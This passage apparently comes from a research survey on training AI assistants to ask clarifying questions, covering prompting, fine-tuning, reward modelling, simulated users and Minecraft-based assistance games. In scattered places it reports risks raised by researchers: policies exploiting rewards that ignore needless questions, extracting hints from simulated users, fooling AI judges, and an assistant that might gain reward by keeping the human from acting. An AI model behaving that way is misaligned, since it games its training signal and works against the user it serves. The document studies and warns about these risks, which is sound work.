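Zhang and Choi argue that labelling an utterance as vague or clear is too crude for this purpose. "She's from Boston" could refer to the Boston in Georgia, but hardly anyone means that, so a sensible assistant wouldn't ask. The label also doesn't account for how much a particular user minds being interrupted.

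*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares human and AI builders who place blocks following an architect's instructions. The human builders' questions were only weakly correlated with ambiguous wording and had more to do with uncertainty about the goal, such as which way the blocks should face. They also checked their work with questions like "like that?", which the AI builders never did.

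Recordings of real assistants would capture this behaviour, along with their bad habits. If the assistants skip questions to finish conversations sooner, the model will learn to skip them too.

### Prompting instead of training

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, got a GPT-3 model to ask clarifying questions without any fine-tuning. Their method works as follows:

1. A user asks a question.
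2. The model reads a few example questions marked as ambiguous or not, followed by the user's question. The probability it gives to "True" as the next word serves as an estimate of how ambiguous the question is.
3. If the question is ambiguous, another prompt leads the model to write a clarifying question.
4. The user replies, and the model answers with the whole exchange in view.

They tested this on 200 trivia questions, each paired with a vaguer version. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" Another language model played the user and could see the precise version. A correct answer scored 1, or 0.8 if the model had asked for clarification when the question was already clear.

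The model scored 34.25% by default and 37.50% when simply told to ask about ambiguous questions. It scored 48.25% when it always asked and 54.40% with the full method. Without the penalty, it scored 53.5% when it always asked and 54.75% with the full method. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from asking, and the detection step mainly spared users needless questions.

These results suggest that the model could already detect some ambiguity but didn't act on it. They don't show that prompting beats fine-tuning, because a missing name is easy to notice, whereas many of the ambiguities in AmbigQA only become apparent after reading a Wikipedia page.

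Su and Cardie found the same pattern on AmbigQA in ten models, mostly released between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also flagged many clear ones. When given the question to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

That default has since changed. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), the tested assistants averaged 24.2% on asking clarifying questions, but GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1, then among the newest, scored 62.2% to 81.4%. Twelve older models scored under 10%. The benchmark can't show which part of the newer models' training made the difference.

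### Supervised training since 2025

Recent work has mostly trained smaller models on examples of good clarification. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) presents ClarifyCoder, a programming model fine-tuned to ask about unclear requirements. It asked questions in 63.61% of test cases, compared with 28.25% for the next best model, and 51.93% of its questions were judged good, compared with 23.03%.

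He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, trained a small model on 3,509 conversations to decide whether the user's last message needed clarification and, if so, to write the question. It classified 96.6% of test conversations correctly, more than any of the seven prompted models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompted models tended to ask too often or too rarely.

The choice of examples mattered more than model size here. The training set included 742 questions that look ambiguous but aren't, such as a question about "this division" from someone who has already named their division. Many were a large language model's failed attempts at ambiguous questions. Without these examples, accuracy on borderline cases dropped sharply. People also find these cases hard. Two of the researchers independently labelled 80 conversations and disagreed on four, all of this kind.

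A model can ask at the right moment and still give a wrong answer. Before fine-tuning, Su and Healey's two models asked on 0.3% and 5% of ambiguous turns, where asking was the correct action. After fine-tuning, they asked on 68% and 71% of those turns, while their rate of correct actions on clear turns barely changed. Overall final-answer accuracy rose much less, from 26% to 34% for the Llama model and from 18% to 31% for the Qwen model.

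Even when the models asked a clarifying question on an ambiguous turn, they reached a correct answer only 28% and 18% of the time. Su and Healey conclude that the main bottleneck is answering after the user has replied. But the questions must also be partly at fault, because the simulated user replied "irrelevant" to any question that differed in meaning from the reference one. The models also got fewer than 40% of the clear turns right, so some of the difficulty comes from reading financial tables.

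### Where imitation stops

Imitation can teach any protocol that people can demonstrate. Developers who want an assistant to confirm every payment, or to ask exactly two questions before giving advice, can record conversations that follow the rule. A prompt with a single example can sometimes do the same. The prompt tested in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) shows the model a question, a wait and an answer, and tells it not to keep asking questions or list every possible meaning.

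Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, found with a shopping game that longer protocols need many more demonstrations. A user refers to an item, and the model either names the item or asks about one attribute, such as its brand or price. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.1, with at most three questions. The demonstrator is a program that knows which item the user means and always asks the question that best narrows down the possible items.

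After 150 training episodes, a model trained to imitate this program was almost perfect at deciding when to ask a question, though the game makes that easy by listing only one item whenever the request is clear. Naming the right item after asking was harder. In episodes that needed two or more questions, the model did so 33% of the time after 150 episodes, 71% after 11,035, and 88% after a further 18,600 synthetic ones.

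Imitation also doesn't teach a model how bad each mistake is. Its training loss treats an unnecessary question and a wrong answer alike, as departures from the demonstration. In the shopping game, when two items are still possible, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking one decisive question and then answering earns 0.9. If the penalty for a question were more than 1, guessing would be better, but the imitating model would keep asking until someone wrote new demonstrations.

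Training on rewards can take such costs into account, but so far it has struggled to improve on imitating good demonstrations. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's imitation-trained model earned an average reward of 0.938, against 0.584 for a policy that never asked questions. Training that model further with two existing reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and ArCHer, lowered its reward to 0.926 and 0.918. Their own method, BACE, reached 0.940. It leaves the imitation-trained model unchanged and trains a small additional component to choose between the question and the answer that the model proposes.

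The demonstrator in this game was close to perfect, which left almost no room to improve on it. BACE helped more when it started from a weaker imitating model. One trained only on the real episodes earned 0.908, and BACE raised that to 0.945 after 2,000 episodes. But BACE also keeps a list of the items still possible, and over 99% of its decisions in the main experiment followed a rule that a programmer could have written by hand, which is to ask while more than one item remains. The rewards also came from the game's exact scoring, whereas a learned reward model would add its own errors.

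## Training a reward model and a policy on conversations

Training a policy by reward modelling takes six steps. Developers write down the protocol, gather conversations, have someone judge them, fit a reward model to the judgements, train the policy against that model with a simulated user, and repeat the cycle with conversations from the new policy. The recent systems closest to the 2022 proposal do not fit a reward model. They take their rewards from an AI judge or a check of the final answer, so their results only partly answer whether reward modelling can teach these protocols.

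### Writing the protocol down

Most protocols mix rules that a program can check with rules that take judgement. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) score the two kinds separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to make travel and restaurant bookings for users. The model had to put its private reasoning inside one pair of markers and its clarifying question inside another. A program gave 1 point for correct markers in the right order, and an AI judge scored the question. The format score soon reached its maximum and stayed there.

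Rules that require judgement are harder to score, because annotators who want a quick answer may give a low rating to an assistant that asks a question the protocol requires. Asking annotators "did the assistant confirm the date before booking?" removes most of that conflict, since an annotator who dislikes the delay can still answer yes.

DeepMind (2022) took this approach with Sparrow, a research chatbot. Its researchers split the requirements for good dialogue into plain-language rules and asked raters about each one separately. They then trained reward models that take both a conversation and a rule as input. After training, participants who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time. They succeeded roughly three times as often with the original dialogue model.

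Sparrow is the best evidence here that reward modelling can make a system follow written rules, because people supplied the judgements. It is weaker evidence that reward modelling can teach a full protocol. A violation rate suits rules that prohibit something, but a protocol also requires specific actions at specific moments, such as asking a question before the first answer and changing the answer after the reply. A chatbot could avoid every prohibited act without taking any of these actions.

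### Gathering conversations

The reward model needs examples of the assistant both asking and not asking clarifying questions in similar situations. To create them, Acikgoz and colleagues started from MultiWOZ 2.4, a public collection of booking dialogues. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write about 25,000 new dialogues with ambiguities added at various points, and kept only those that succeeded through clarification. For one comparison, they also made matching failures, in which the user has the same goal but the assistant doesn't ask and the booking goes wrong.

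Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, added clarifying questions to a model's reasoning where its uncertainty was highest. They found these points in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning by looking for the sentences whose words had the lowest average probability. GPT-4o-mini then inserted a question and a user's reply at those points, and a smaller reasoning model was trained to imitate the results.

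Imitation lowered that model's accuracy on maths problems with vague opening requests from 15.2% to 9.7%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 32.7%. The early examples therefore don't have to teach the model to ask good questions, as long as they get it to ask questions.

Another model can write the conversations used to train the reward model, but the policy may never produce anything like them. Sampling from the policy itself trains the reward model on the kind of conversations it will have to score, but this only works once the policy asks questions reasonably often.

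### Judging the conversations

The user is the ideal judge because they know what they wanted, but collecting their ratings is expensive. For *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid crowd workers $10 for each conversation with an assistant, and the conversations averaged 28 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 rated conversations would cost $100,000 and take workers about 4,700 hours.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, replaced most of this work with simulation. They used factual questions from AmbigQA and the larger dataset it draws on, which already list the acceptable answers. Their labelling works as follows:

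1. The policy writes six candidate clarifying questions for a request. In the version that may also answer at once, a direct answer joins the candidates.
2. For each listed answer, a simulated user who wants that answer replies to each clarifying question.
3. Another model answers the request in light of the reply.
4. A question's score is the share of simulated users who end up with the answer they wanted. A direct answer gets a score in the same way, and wins ties.

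The policy trains on pairs of candidates ranked by their scores. Zhang and colleagues say human annotators could also carry out the scheme by replying to the questions themselves and judging the final answers.

Averaging over users before comparing avoids the majority problem that affects ordinary comparisons. In the earlier example about computers, the machine's date satisfies 70% of users and the question satisfies all of them, so the question wins. However, the method doesn't penalize asking, apart from the rule about ties. A question that satisfies one more user than the best guess always wins, even if most people would find it irritating. Rare meanings also count as much as common ones, as in the 2022 test.

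Zhang and colleagues compared the labels with a more standard alternative. They first trained three base models to imitate clarifying questions written by GPT-4, then trained each one further on different rankings of the same candidate questions. One ranking came from Starling, an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the listed answers that it finds.

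| Model's training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitates clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then ranked by single-reply reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Then ranked by simulated future turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The single-reply reward model helped one base model and made little difference to the other two. Labels from simulated future turns improved all three by 5 to 7 points over imitation. Since the candidate questions were the same, the difference comes from the ranking. The argument for scoring finished conversations predicts this result.

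Some of the gain may be an artefact of the simulated user, which knows the correct answer to the factual question, unlike a real user. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can still give hints. The test set includes 788 questions with only one listed answer, where there should be nothing to clarify. On these, the models trained on future turns beat the ones that answered directly by 12 to 15 points, about the same margin as on ambiguous questions. Their lead over the single-reply reward model was 7 points on the unambiguous questions and only 3 to 5 on the ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. The policy may also have learned to draw hints out of users who already knew the answer.

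The gains were smaller when the policy could choose whether to ask. F1 rose by 3.0 points for Llama 2, 0.9 for Llama 3 and 4.3 for Gemma, compared with an imitation-trained model that had the same choice. The Llama 2 policy answered 44% of questions directly. Its decisions matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a policy that asked equally often but at random. A separate classifier trained to decide when to ask matched the labels 59.0% of the time but led to slightly worse answers. Matching the labels more closely needn't improve answers, because asking about an ambiguous question doesn't help if the model can't answer the clarified version either.

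Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to longer conversations. In the notation used earlier, the score of a reply $a$ after conversation $c$ with a user whose goal is $\theta$ is

$$V(c, a, \theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, U(\tau, \theta) \mid c, a, \theta \,\big]$$

where the average runs over simulated ways the conversation could continue. The final score $U$ adds a measure of task success and an AI judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. Simulating every conversation to its end would cost too much, so they look ahead a fixed number of turns. Two turns gave the best balance of quality and cost.

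They checked whether looking ahead matters by training other versions on immediate scores. On document editing, versions that looked ahead one to three turns did better than those trained on scores for the current reply alone, including one that used the same components without the look-ahead. One of their examples shows why. A user asks for a function to split a text file into words. One reply supplies code that makes several unrequested assumptions, and the other asks about them. An AI judge of helpfulness preferred the code. The task check gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Scores that looked ahead two or three turns strongly favoured the question.

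The trained model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, also did better than the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions. Accuracy on maths problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, the share of working programs rose from 11% to 13%, and similarity to the target document rose from 35.0 to 36.8 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of word overlap. Engagement rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on document editing, but an AI judge's rating of engagement was part of the reward, so that increase mostly shows that the training worked as designed. The modest gains in task success are more informative.

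Wu and colleagues score replies for one goal at a time. If they turn those scores into comparison pairs, a guess that happens to match the goal will rank above a good question, and the majority problem returns. This is less visible in open-ended tasks, because a first guess at a whole document is rarely right. It would matter more for requests with two plausible meanings.

### Fitting the reward model

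Neither group fits a reward model to its labels. Zhang and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without an intermediate model. It minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_0)$ in place of the reward score. The substitution works because the best policy under the usual penalty multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a factor shared by all replies, so $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_0)$ equals the reward plus a constant. In theory, DPO is close to reward modelling, with the policy acting as its own reward model. In practice, developers have no separate model to score replies, so when the policy starts having new kinds of conversation, someone has to label more pairs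 before training can continue.

Wu and colleagues see it as an advantage that their method doesn't use a reward model, because reward models often take a lot of resources and time to train. But scoring each reply then takes more computation, because their method has to generate several possible continuations of the conversation, with two models taking turns. A reward model trained on the results of such simulations could estimate the same score in a single pass. It could also learn from real users' ratings, which a simulation can't produce.

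A learned reward model matters most for protocols that conflict with what people prefer. Suppose a rule model estimates the probability $v(\tau, g)$ that a conversation $\tau$ breaks the rule $g$. Developers can then combine it with an ordinary preference score:

$$R(\tau) = r(\tau) - \lambda \sum_i v(\tau, g_i)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for breaking a rule. In the example about computers, comparisons between first replies give the guess a score 0.85 higher than the question. Suppose a protocol requires a question whenever a request has two meanings. If the rule model is 90% sure that guessing broke this rule and 5% sure that asking did, any $\lambda$ above 1 makes the question score higher. For a subtler ambiguity, the rule model might be only 40% sure that guessing broke the rule, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 2.4. With a weight of 1.5, the policy would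 learn to follow the rule in obvious cases and break it in subtle ones. Raising the weight further makes the policy more sensitive to the rule model's mistakes, including false positives.

A rule-conditioned model takes the rule as an input, so it might also be able to score conversations against rules it never saw in training. If so, developers could teach a new protocol by writing it down, without collecting new judgements. DeepMind's 8% figure concerns its own set of rules, so it doesn't test whether the model can handle new ones.

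More recent systems put the rules in an AI judge's prompt. Acikgoz and colleagues' rubric covers whether a question targets the missing information, is clear, narrows the uncertainty, follows from the conversation and helps complete the task. Someone could replace this rubric with another protocol in minutes. The policy would then learn the judge's interpretation of that protocol, and training includes no human judgements that could correct it.

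### Training the policy

The policy now holds conversations with a simulated user and receives a score. Acikgoz et al. and Chen et al. both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy produces a group of attempts from the same starting point, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Chen et al. update the policy only on its own words, not the simulated user's replies, because otherwise it would also learn to write the user's side.

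They also combine a check of the final answer with an AI judge's opinion of the questions. Their reward works out as

$$R = S \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \big(1 + \mathbb{1}[\text{asked}] \cdot E \cdot H\big), \qquad E = \frac{N_{\max} - n}{N_{\max} - 1}$$

Here $S$ is a fixed base score, $n$ is the number of clarifying turns, $N_{\max}$ is the maximum allowed and $H$ is the judge's rating of how helpful the questions were, from 0 to 1. A wrong answer gets no reward, so the policy can't collect points by asking impressive questions and then failing the task.

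Under this formula, asking a question can raise the reward for a correct answer. With a maximum of five turns, a correct answer earns $S$ without a question and $1.5S$ after one question that the judge rates 0.5. Even a needless question raises the reward if the judge rates it above zero, although Chen and colleagues write that the reward teaches the policy to answer clear requests directly. In the earlier example, a question lowered the score, whereas here only further questions reduce the bonus.

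The resulting system, PIR, did well on tasks where the opening request was vague. A useful control is a version trained the same way but without a user, so it had to fill in the missing information itself.

| Task | Before training | Trained without a user | Trained with a simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (accuracy) | 15.2 | 20.8 | 32.7 |
| Programming (working programs) | 9.1 | 10.9 | 22.9 |
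| Document editing (BLEU) | 34.9 | 41.1 | 41.4 |

Talking to the user accounts for most of the improvement in maths and nearly all of it in programming, but adds almost nothing in document editing. Removing the reward for good questions lowered maths accuracy from 32.7% to 27.5%. Imitation reached 9.7%, so most of the improvement over it came from checking the final answer. Rewarding only short exchanges lowered accuracy to 25.1%, and rewarding only helpfulness led to the most turns.

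Acikgoz and colleagues, by contrast, gave no reward for completing the task. Their policy still completed 46.2% of bookings, compared with 25.6% before training and 44.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. The average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Good questions, as the judge defined them, therefore helped users.

In a comparison of training methods, learning from preferences worked better than imitation. Imitating the successful dialogues raised completion only to 28.8%. DPO, which paired those dialogues with the matching failures, reached 45.7%, too close to 46.2% for the difference to mean much. The policy apparently learned far more from also seeing what happens when the assistant doesn't ask than from good examples alone. The setting was fairly closed, however, because the tests drew on the same split of MultiWOZ as the training data, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the dialogues, judged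 the questions and played the user.

This reward also can't teach the policy to leave a question out, because a message without a marked question can earn only part of the format score and nothing from the judge. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that they don't penalise unnecessary questions and that a policy might exploit this.

Two of the systems were tested on when to ask for clarification, using the same set of questions, which people had labelled as ambiguous or clear. Neither had trained on these questions.

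| Model | Asks about ambiguous questions | Answers clear questions directly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 90.4% | 53.3% |
| PIR (Chen and colleagues) | 49.5% | 70.5% | 60.0% |
| CollabLLM (Wu and colleagues) | 52.8% | 72.3% | 62.6% |

A policy that asked at random would average 50%. Both trained systems asked about half the ambiguous questions, but they also asked about more than a quarter of the clear ones, roughly three times as often as Llama 3.1 8B. Training mainly made them ask more often and only slightly improved their choice of when to ask. This is consistent with rewards that penalize unnecessary questions little or not at all.

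### What each source of reward can show

Sorted by the source of their rewards, the results look like this, and only the first column is standard reward modelling:

| System | Learned reward model | AI judge | Check of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow (DeepMind) | Yes, from raters' judgements of each rule | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, comparison version | Yes, from comparisons of single replies | No | No |
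| Zhang and colleagues, main version | No | No | Simulated users get the right answer |
| CollabLLM (Wu and colleagues) | No | Rates engagement | Compares with a reference solution |
| PIR (Chen and colleagues) | No | Rates questions if the answer is right | Final answer is correct |
| SpeakRL (Acikgoz and colleagues) | No | Rates questions | Program checks the format only |

Training a policy with checks of its final answer shows that it can learn to ask questions and use the replies when the score reflects how the conversation turned out. These checks make no mistakes about correctness, so the results can't show how well the method works when the score is a reward model's fallible prediction of what users think. The checks also require someone to already know the right answer, which rules out most advice and most of the work that oversight protocols are for.

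An AI judge is closer to a learned reward model, because it is also a fallible model that scores behaviour, and the policy may find ways to exploit it. But no particular people have taught it what these users want. If it gets the protocol wrong, more training won't help, whereas developers can improve a learned reward model by collecting more judgements.

Two of the six results use a learned reward model. Zhang and colleagues' comparison version shows, as expected, that a reward model for single replies does a poor job of training a chatbot to ask clarifying questions. Sparrow shows that training on people's judgements of whether a chatbot broke explicit rules can make it break them less often. None of the six tests the 2022 proposal to train a reward model on judgements of whole exchanges.

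### Simulated and real users

All four recent systems train with a simulated user. The simpler way to build one is to prompt a language model. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a hidden goal, a description of typical user behaviour and an instruction to match the style of the user's earlier messages. The other way is to train a model on example replies, as Zhang and colleagues did. They used this cheaper model during training and GPT-4 in the tests, partly to keep the policy from adapting to the quirks of one simulator.

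Simulated users differ from people in ways that affect what the policy learns, most seriously in what they know. When Chen and colleagues tested their maths-trained policy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 25.6% with Llama 3.1 8B as the user and 45.5% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 19.8% for the untrained model. GPT-4o-mini scores 81.4% on its own, so the policy was probably getting facts from the simulated user. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence that the policy detects gaps in its information and uses feedback to fill them. That may be true, but someone who asks a trivia question usually doesn't know the answer. The simulated user should know what the person wants and otherwise know only what that person would.

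Simulated users don't lose patience as real people do, and Chen and colleagues warn that theirs may miss the noise and changing goals of real conversations and may favour the habits of the majority. Training with a stronger simulator, GPT-4o-mini instead of Llama 3.1 8B, raised the policy's maths accuracy from 32.7% to 34.0% and its average number of turns from 1.8 to 2.3.

Despite these differences, the trained behaviour carried over to people in two studies. Wu and colleagues asked 201 crowd workers to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with a randomly assigned assistant. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than those who used the untrained one. They also finished 15.6% faster than people whose assistant was only prompted to ask questions, because that assistant often asked unnecessary ones. Of the trained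 model's users, 56.9% rated their document 9 or more out of 10, compared with 39.3% of the untrained model's users. Some still complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

The workers had to take at least eight turns with the assistant, so the study can't show how many people would have left when the assistant asked them something. It also compares the trained model with untrained ones, not with one trained on immediate rewards, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from looking ahead.

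Chen and colleagues ran a smaller study in which eight members of their research group compared assistants on maths problems with a missing piece of information, without knowing which assistant was which. Participants preferred PIR to the reasoning model it started from in 52% of comparisons and preferred the original in 20%. Against an ordinary chat model, they preferred PIR in 35% of comparisons and the chat model in 22%, and the rest were ties. Every problem required a clarifying question, so an assistant that always asked one would have done well, and the participants weren't typical users.

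In both studies, people evaluated only the finished systems. The ratings that Wu and colleagues collected would be good training data for a reward model, since they are numerical scores from users who knew their own goals and had seen the whole conversation. But 201 conversations are too few to train one from scratch. A developer could train a reward model on many simulated conversations and then fine-tune it on a few thousand real ones, which would at least correct the simulator's most common mistakes.

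### Refreshing the data

As the policy changes, so do its conversations, and judgements of the old ones become less useful. Labels from simulated future turns also go out of date, because they rely on forecasts of the policy's next message. Zhang and colleagues scored questions by the answers of a separate model, trained only to answer after clarification. When they merged the two models into one that did both, F1 fell from 32.8 to 28.7 for Llama 2, and by less for the other two base models. Merging may have harmed both skills, but questions that helped the old answering model may also help the new one less.

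To measure what fresh data adds, Wu and colleagues first trained a model with DPO on conversations prepared in advance, then continued with new simulations in which the current policy took part. Maths accuracy rose from 15.5% to 16.5%, the share of working programs from 12.3% to 13.0% and document similarity from 36.4 to 36.8. The gains were again largest where the reward came from a judge's opinion, with the AI judge's engagement ratings rising by 5 to 10 points.

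In simulation, every new conversation is scored automatically. A learned reward model needs new human judgements of the latest policy's conversations in each round, especially the ones the reward model rates most highly, because overoptimisation shows there first. At the crowd workers' rate above, judging 1,000 new conversations would cost $10,000 per round. A company could afford that, but it is expensive for most of the academic groups that have worked on clarifying questions so far, which may be one reason they have used simulated users and AI judges instead.

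## Planning against a model of the user instead

Reward modelling needs fresh human judgements whenever the policy changes much. Laidlaw and colleagues propose to train assistants without them by solving the assistance game directly. Developers choose a distribution over the goals users might have, build a model of how users with each goal behave, and compute the assistant's best response. Because the training program draws the simulated user's goal from this distribution, it can score the result against that goal without human judgements of the conversation.

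### The case against rated replies

The objection discussed earlier is that rating single replies discourages clarifying questions. Such ratings also discourage hedging, so training gives the assistant no reason to keep track of what it doesn't know about the user's goal.

Ratings also reward whatever the rater approves of. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts customer records, and the program works on the three records they try but silently drops duplicates. The user rates it highly, but the same program scores badly if the goal is to pass a set of hidden tests.

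The advantage here comes from scoring against a known goal and doesn't require solving a game. The systems in the previous section that checked final answers also have this advantage.

### A building game with a hidden goal

To test the approach, Laidlaw and colleagues made a game based on Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. A human and an assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. Only the human sees the blueprint of a house. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

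The reward is the progress that both players make in one step. Let $d(s, \theta)$ be the smallest number of actions that would turn the current grid $s$ into the goal house $\theta$, and let $s'$ be the grid after the step:

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would penalise correct blocks.)

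The assistant can't send messages, so it learns about the goal only by watching the human. It can wait to act until the human's actions make the goal clearer. The game therefore tests whether an assistant can act well while uncertain about what someone wants, which is only part of what a clarifying exchange requires.

### How AssistanceZero chooses an action

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero is given the rules, so it can compute the result of any move. An assistant can't, because the result depends on what the human does next and the reward depends on a goal the assistant can't see.

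AssistanceZero's network therefore makes four predictions from the history of the game: which action is best, how much reward will follow, what the goal is, and what the human will do next. To predict the goal, it gives a probability for each type of block in each cell. The search then repeats these steps many times:

1. It picks an action for the assistant, favouring actions that the network recommends, that scored well in earlier simulations, or that it has seldom tried.
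2. It samples the human's action from the network's prediction and works out the new grid.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals.
4. It continues until it reaches a position it hasn't visited before, where the network estimates the reward still to come.
5. It passes the total back to the earlier positions.

The assistant then favours the actions that the search tried most often. In step 3, the estimated reward after history $h'$ is

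$$\hat{R} = \sum_{\theta} \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')\, R(s, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}}; \theta)$$

Suppose the network gives a 60% chance that a cell should contain brick. Placing brick there earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. At 40%, placing it loses 0.2 on average, so the assistant does better to wait or work elsewhere until the human's actions reveal more.

Training alternates between playing and learning. The network learns to recommend the actions the search chose and to predict the resulting reward, the goal and the human's moves. An extra penalty stops its goal predictions from drifting towards the houses it saw most recently.

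### Results in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from trial runs without predicting the goal or planning ahead. Each assistant worked with a simulated human on houses it hadn't seen in training.

| Assistant | Share of house finished | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
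| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that PPO failed because early attempts to place blocks are usually wrong, so the assistant learns to build nothing. The best PPO version was rewarded only for its own actions. They warn that this kind of reward could be dangerous because the assistant might earn more by keeping the human from acting. AssistanceZero did just as well when they turned off the search after training, so its advantage doesn't come from extra computation during play.

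The choice of human model also affected how well the assistants did. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models of human behaviour. After three minutes, real people had finished 25% of the house. A model trained with PPO to build as well as possible had finished 79%, and one trained to imitate the recordings had finished 9%. The best model searched for rewarding actions but favoured those to which the imitation model gave a high probability, and it finished 26%. When they paired each assistant with all eight models, the assistants trained with purely reward-seeking models did worst.

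They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by imitation. That assistant first learned to predict a simulated builder's actions without seeing the goal, then to copy an experienced player acting as the helper. Working with the best human model, the imitation-trained assistant built 2.9% of the house and AssistanceZero built 26%.

In the study with people, 16 participants each built one house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with each of the two AI assistants and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. AssistanceZero also reduced the number of building actions participants needed. It could learn from corrections. When a participant broke one block of a wall that was too high, it removed the other excess blocks.

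These results show that planning can beat imitation and PPO, but not whether it can beat reward modelling. Laidlaw and colleagues left out that comparison because raters in the standard method compare single actions, and it is hard to say whether moving left is better than moving up. Raters could have compared whole building sessions instead. AssistanceZero also trained on exact rewards, which no learned reward model could supply.

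### From Minecraft to language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to apply the approach to chatbots. Each message is an action, and the goals come from a large collection of written task descriptions. One language model, perhaps fine-tuned on real chats, plays a user with one of these tasks. A second model reads the task description and judges whether the conversation completed the task. For programming, hidden tests could replace the second model.

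CollabLLM and PIR already do much of this, but unlike AssistanceZero, they don't explicitly predict the goal or search over what the user may do next. An AI judge also brings back part of the deception problem, because it is given the task but may be unable to verify the answer. Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that the incentive to deceive would be smaller.

Since then, other researchers have applied parts of this approach to language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a conversational assistance game whose reward is the value of the outcome minus a penalty for making the user read questions, write answers or receive the wrong help. The user can set this penalty, and an assistant that plans during the conversation can adjust to a change immediately. In the example about computers, it would switch from asking to guessing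 if the user raised the penalty for a question from 0.1 to 0.4. A policy trained with a reward model would need the setting as an input, or it would treat every user as having average patience.

*Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) uses tree search to choose questions. Its planner looks up the user's likely replies in the recorded attributes of the items that still fit the conversation instead of generating them with a language model, so planning takes little compute. This suits shopping better than open-ended advice, which has no list of items with known attributes.

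Some planning shortcuts remove the assistant's reason to ask the user questions. *MindZero* (2026) trains a small model to keep several hypotheses about the user's mental state, and the assistant averages over the actions suited to each. In the example about computers, an assistant that knew which date the user wanted would never ask for it, so averaging the best actions for each possible date would never lead the assistant to ask either.

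*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) instead assumes that the assistant will know the user's goal after one step. This holds exactly if the user and assistant can independently work out the same unambiguous match between goals and actions. Ambiguous requests don't meet this condition, because users with different goals send the same message.

Planning also can't make up for a simulated user who reveals little. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 50 people played the assistant and questioned simulated shoppers for up to 15 turns. They then ranked 15 items, and their first choice was right only 48% of the time. Other simulators are too helpful. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that assistant models prompted to play users are more cooperative and orderly than real people, and trains a separate model to imitate users. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators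 for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), an assistant trained with a role-playing language model may overfit to a narrow range of conversations and do badly with real people.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train a coding assistant to increase its user's ability to bring about the changes they want, using only existing text and without inferring a reward. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. This training may help an assistant learn when to leave a decision to the user, but it doesn't directly teach it to ask what the user wants.

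### What an efficient algorithm can guarantee

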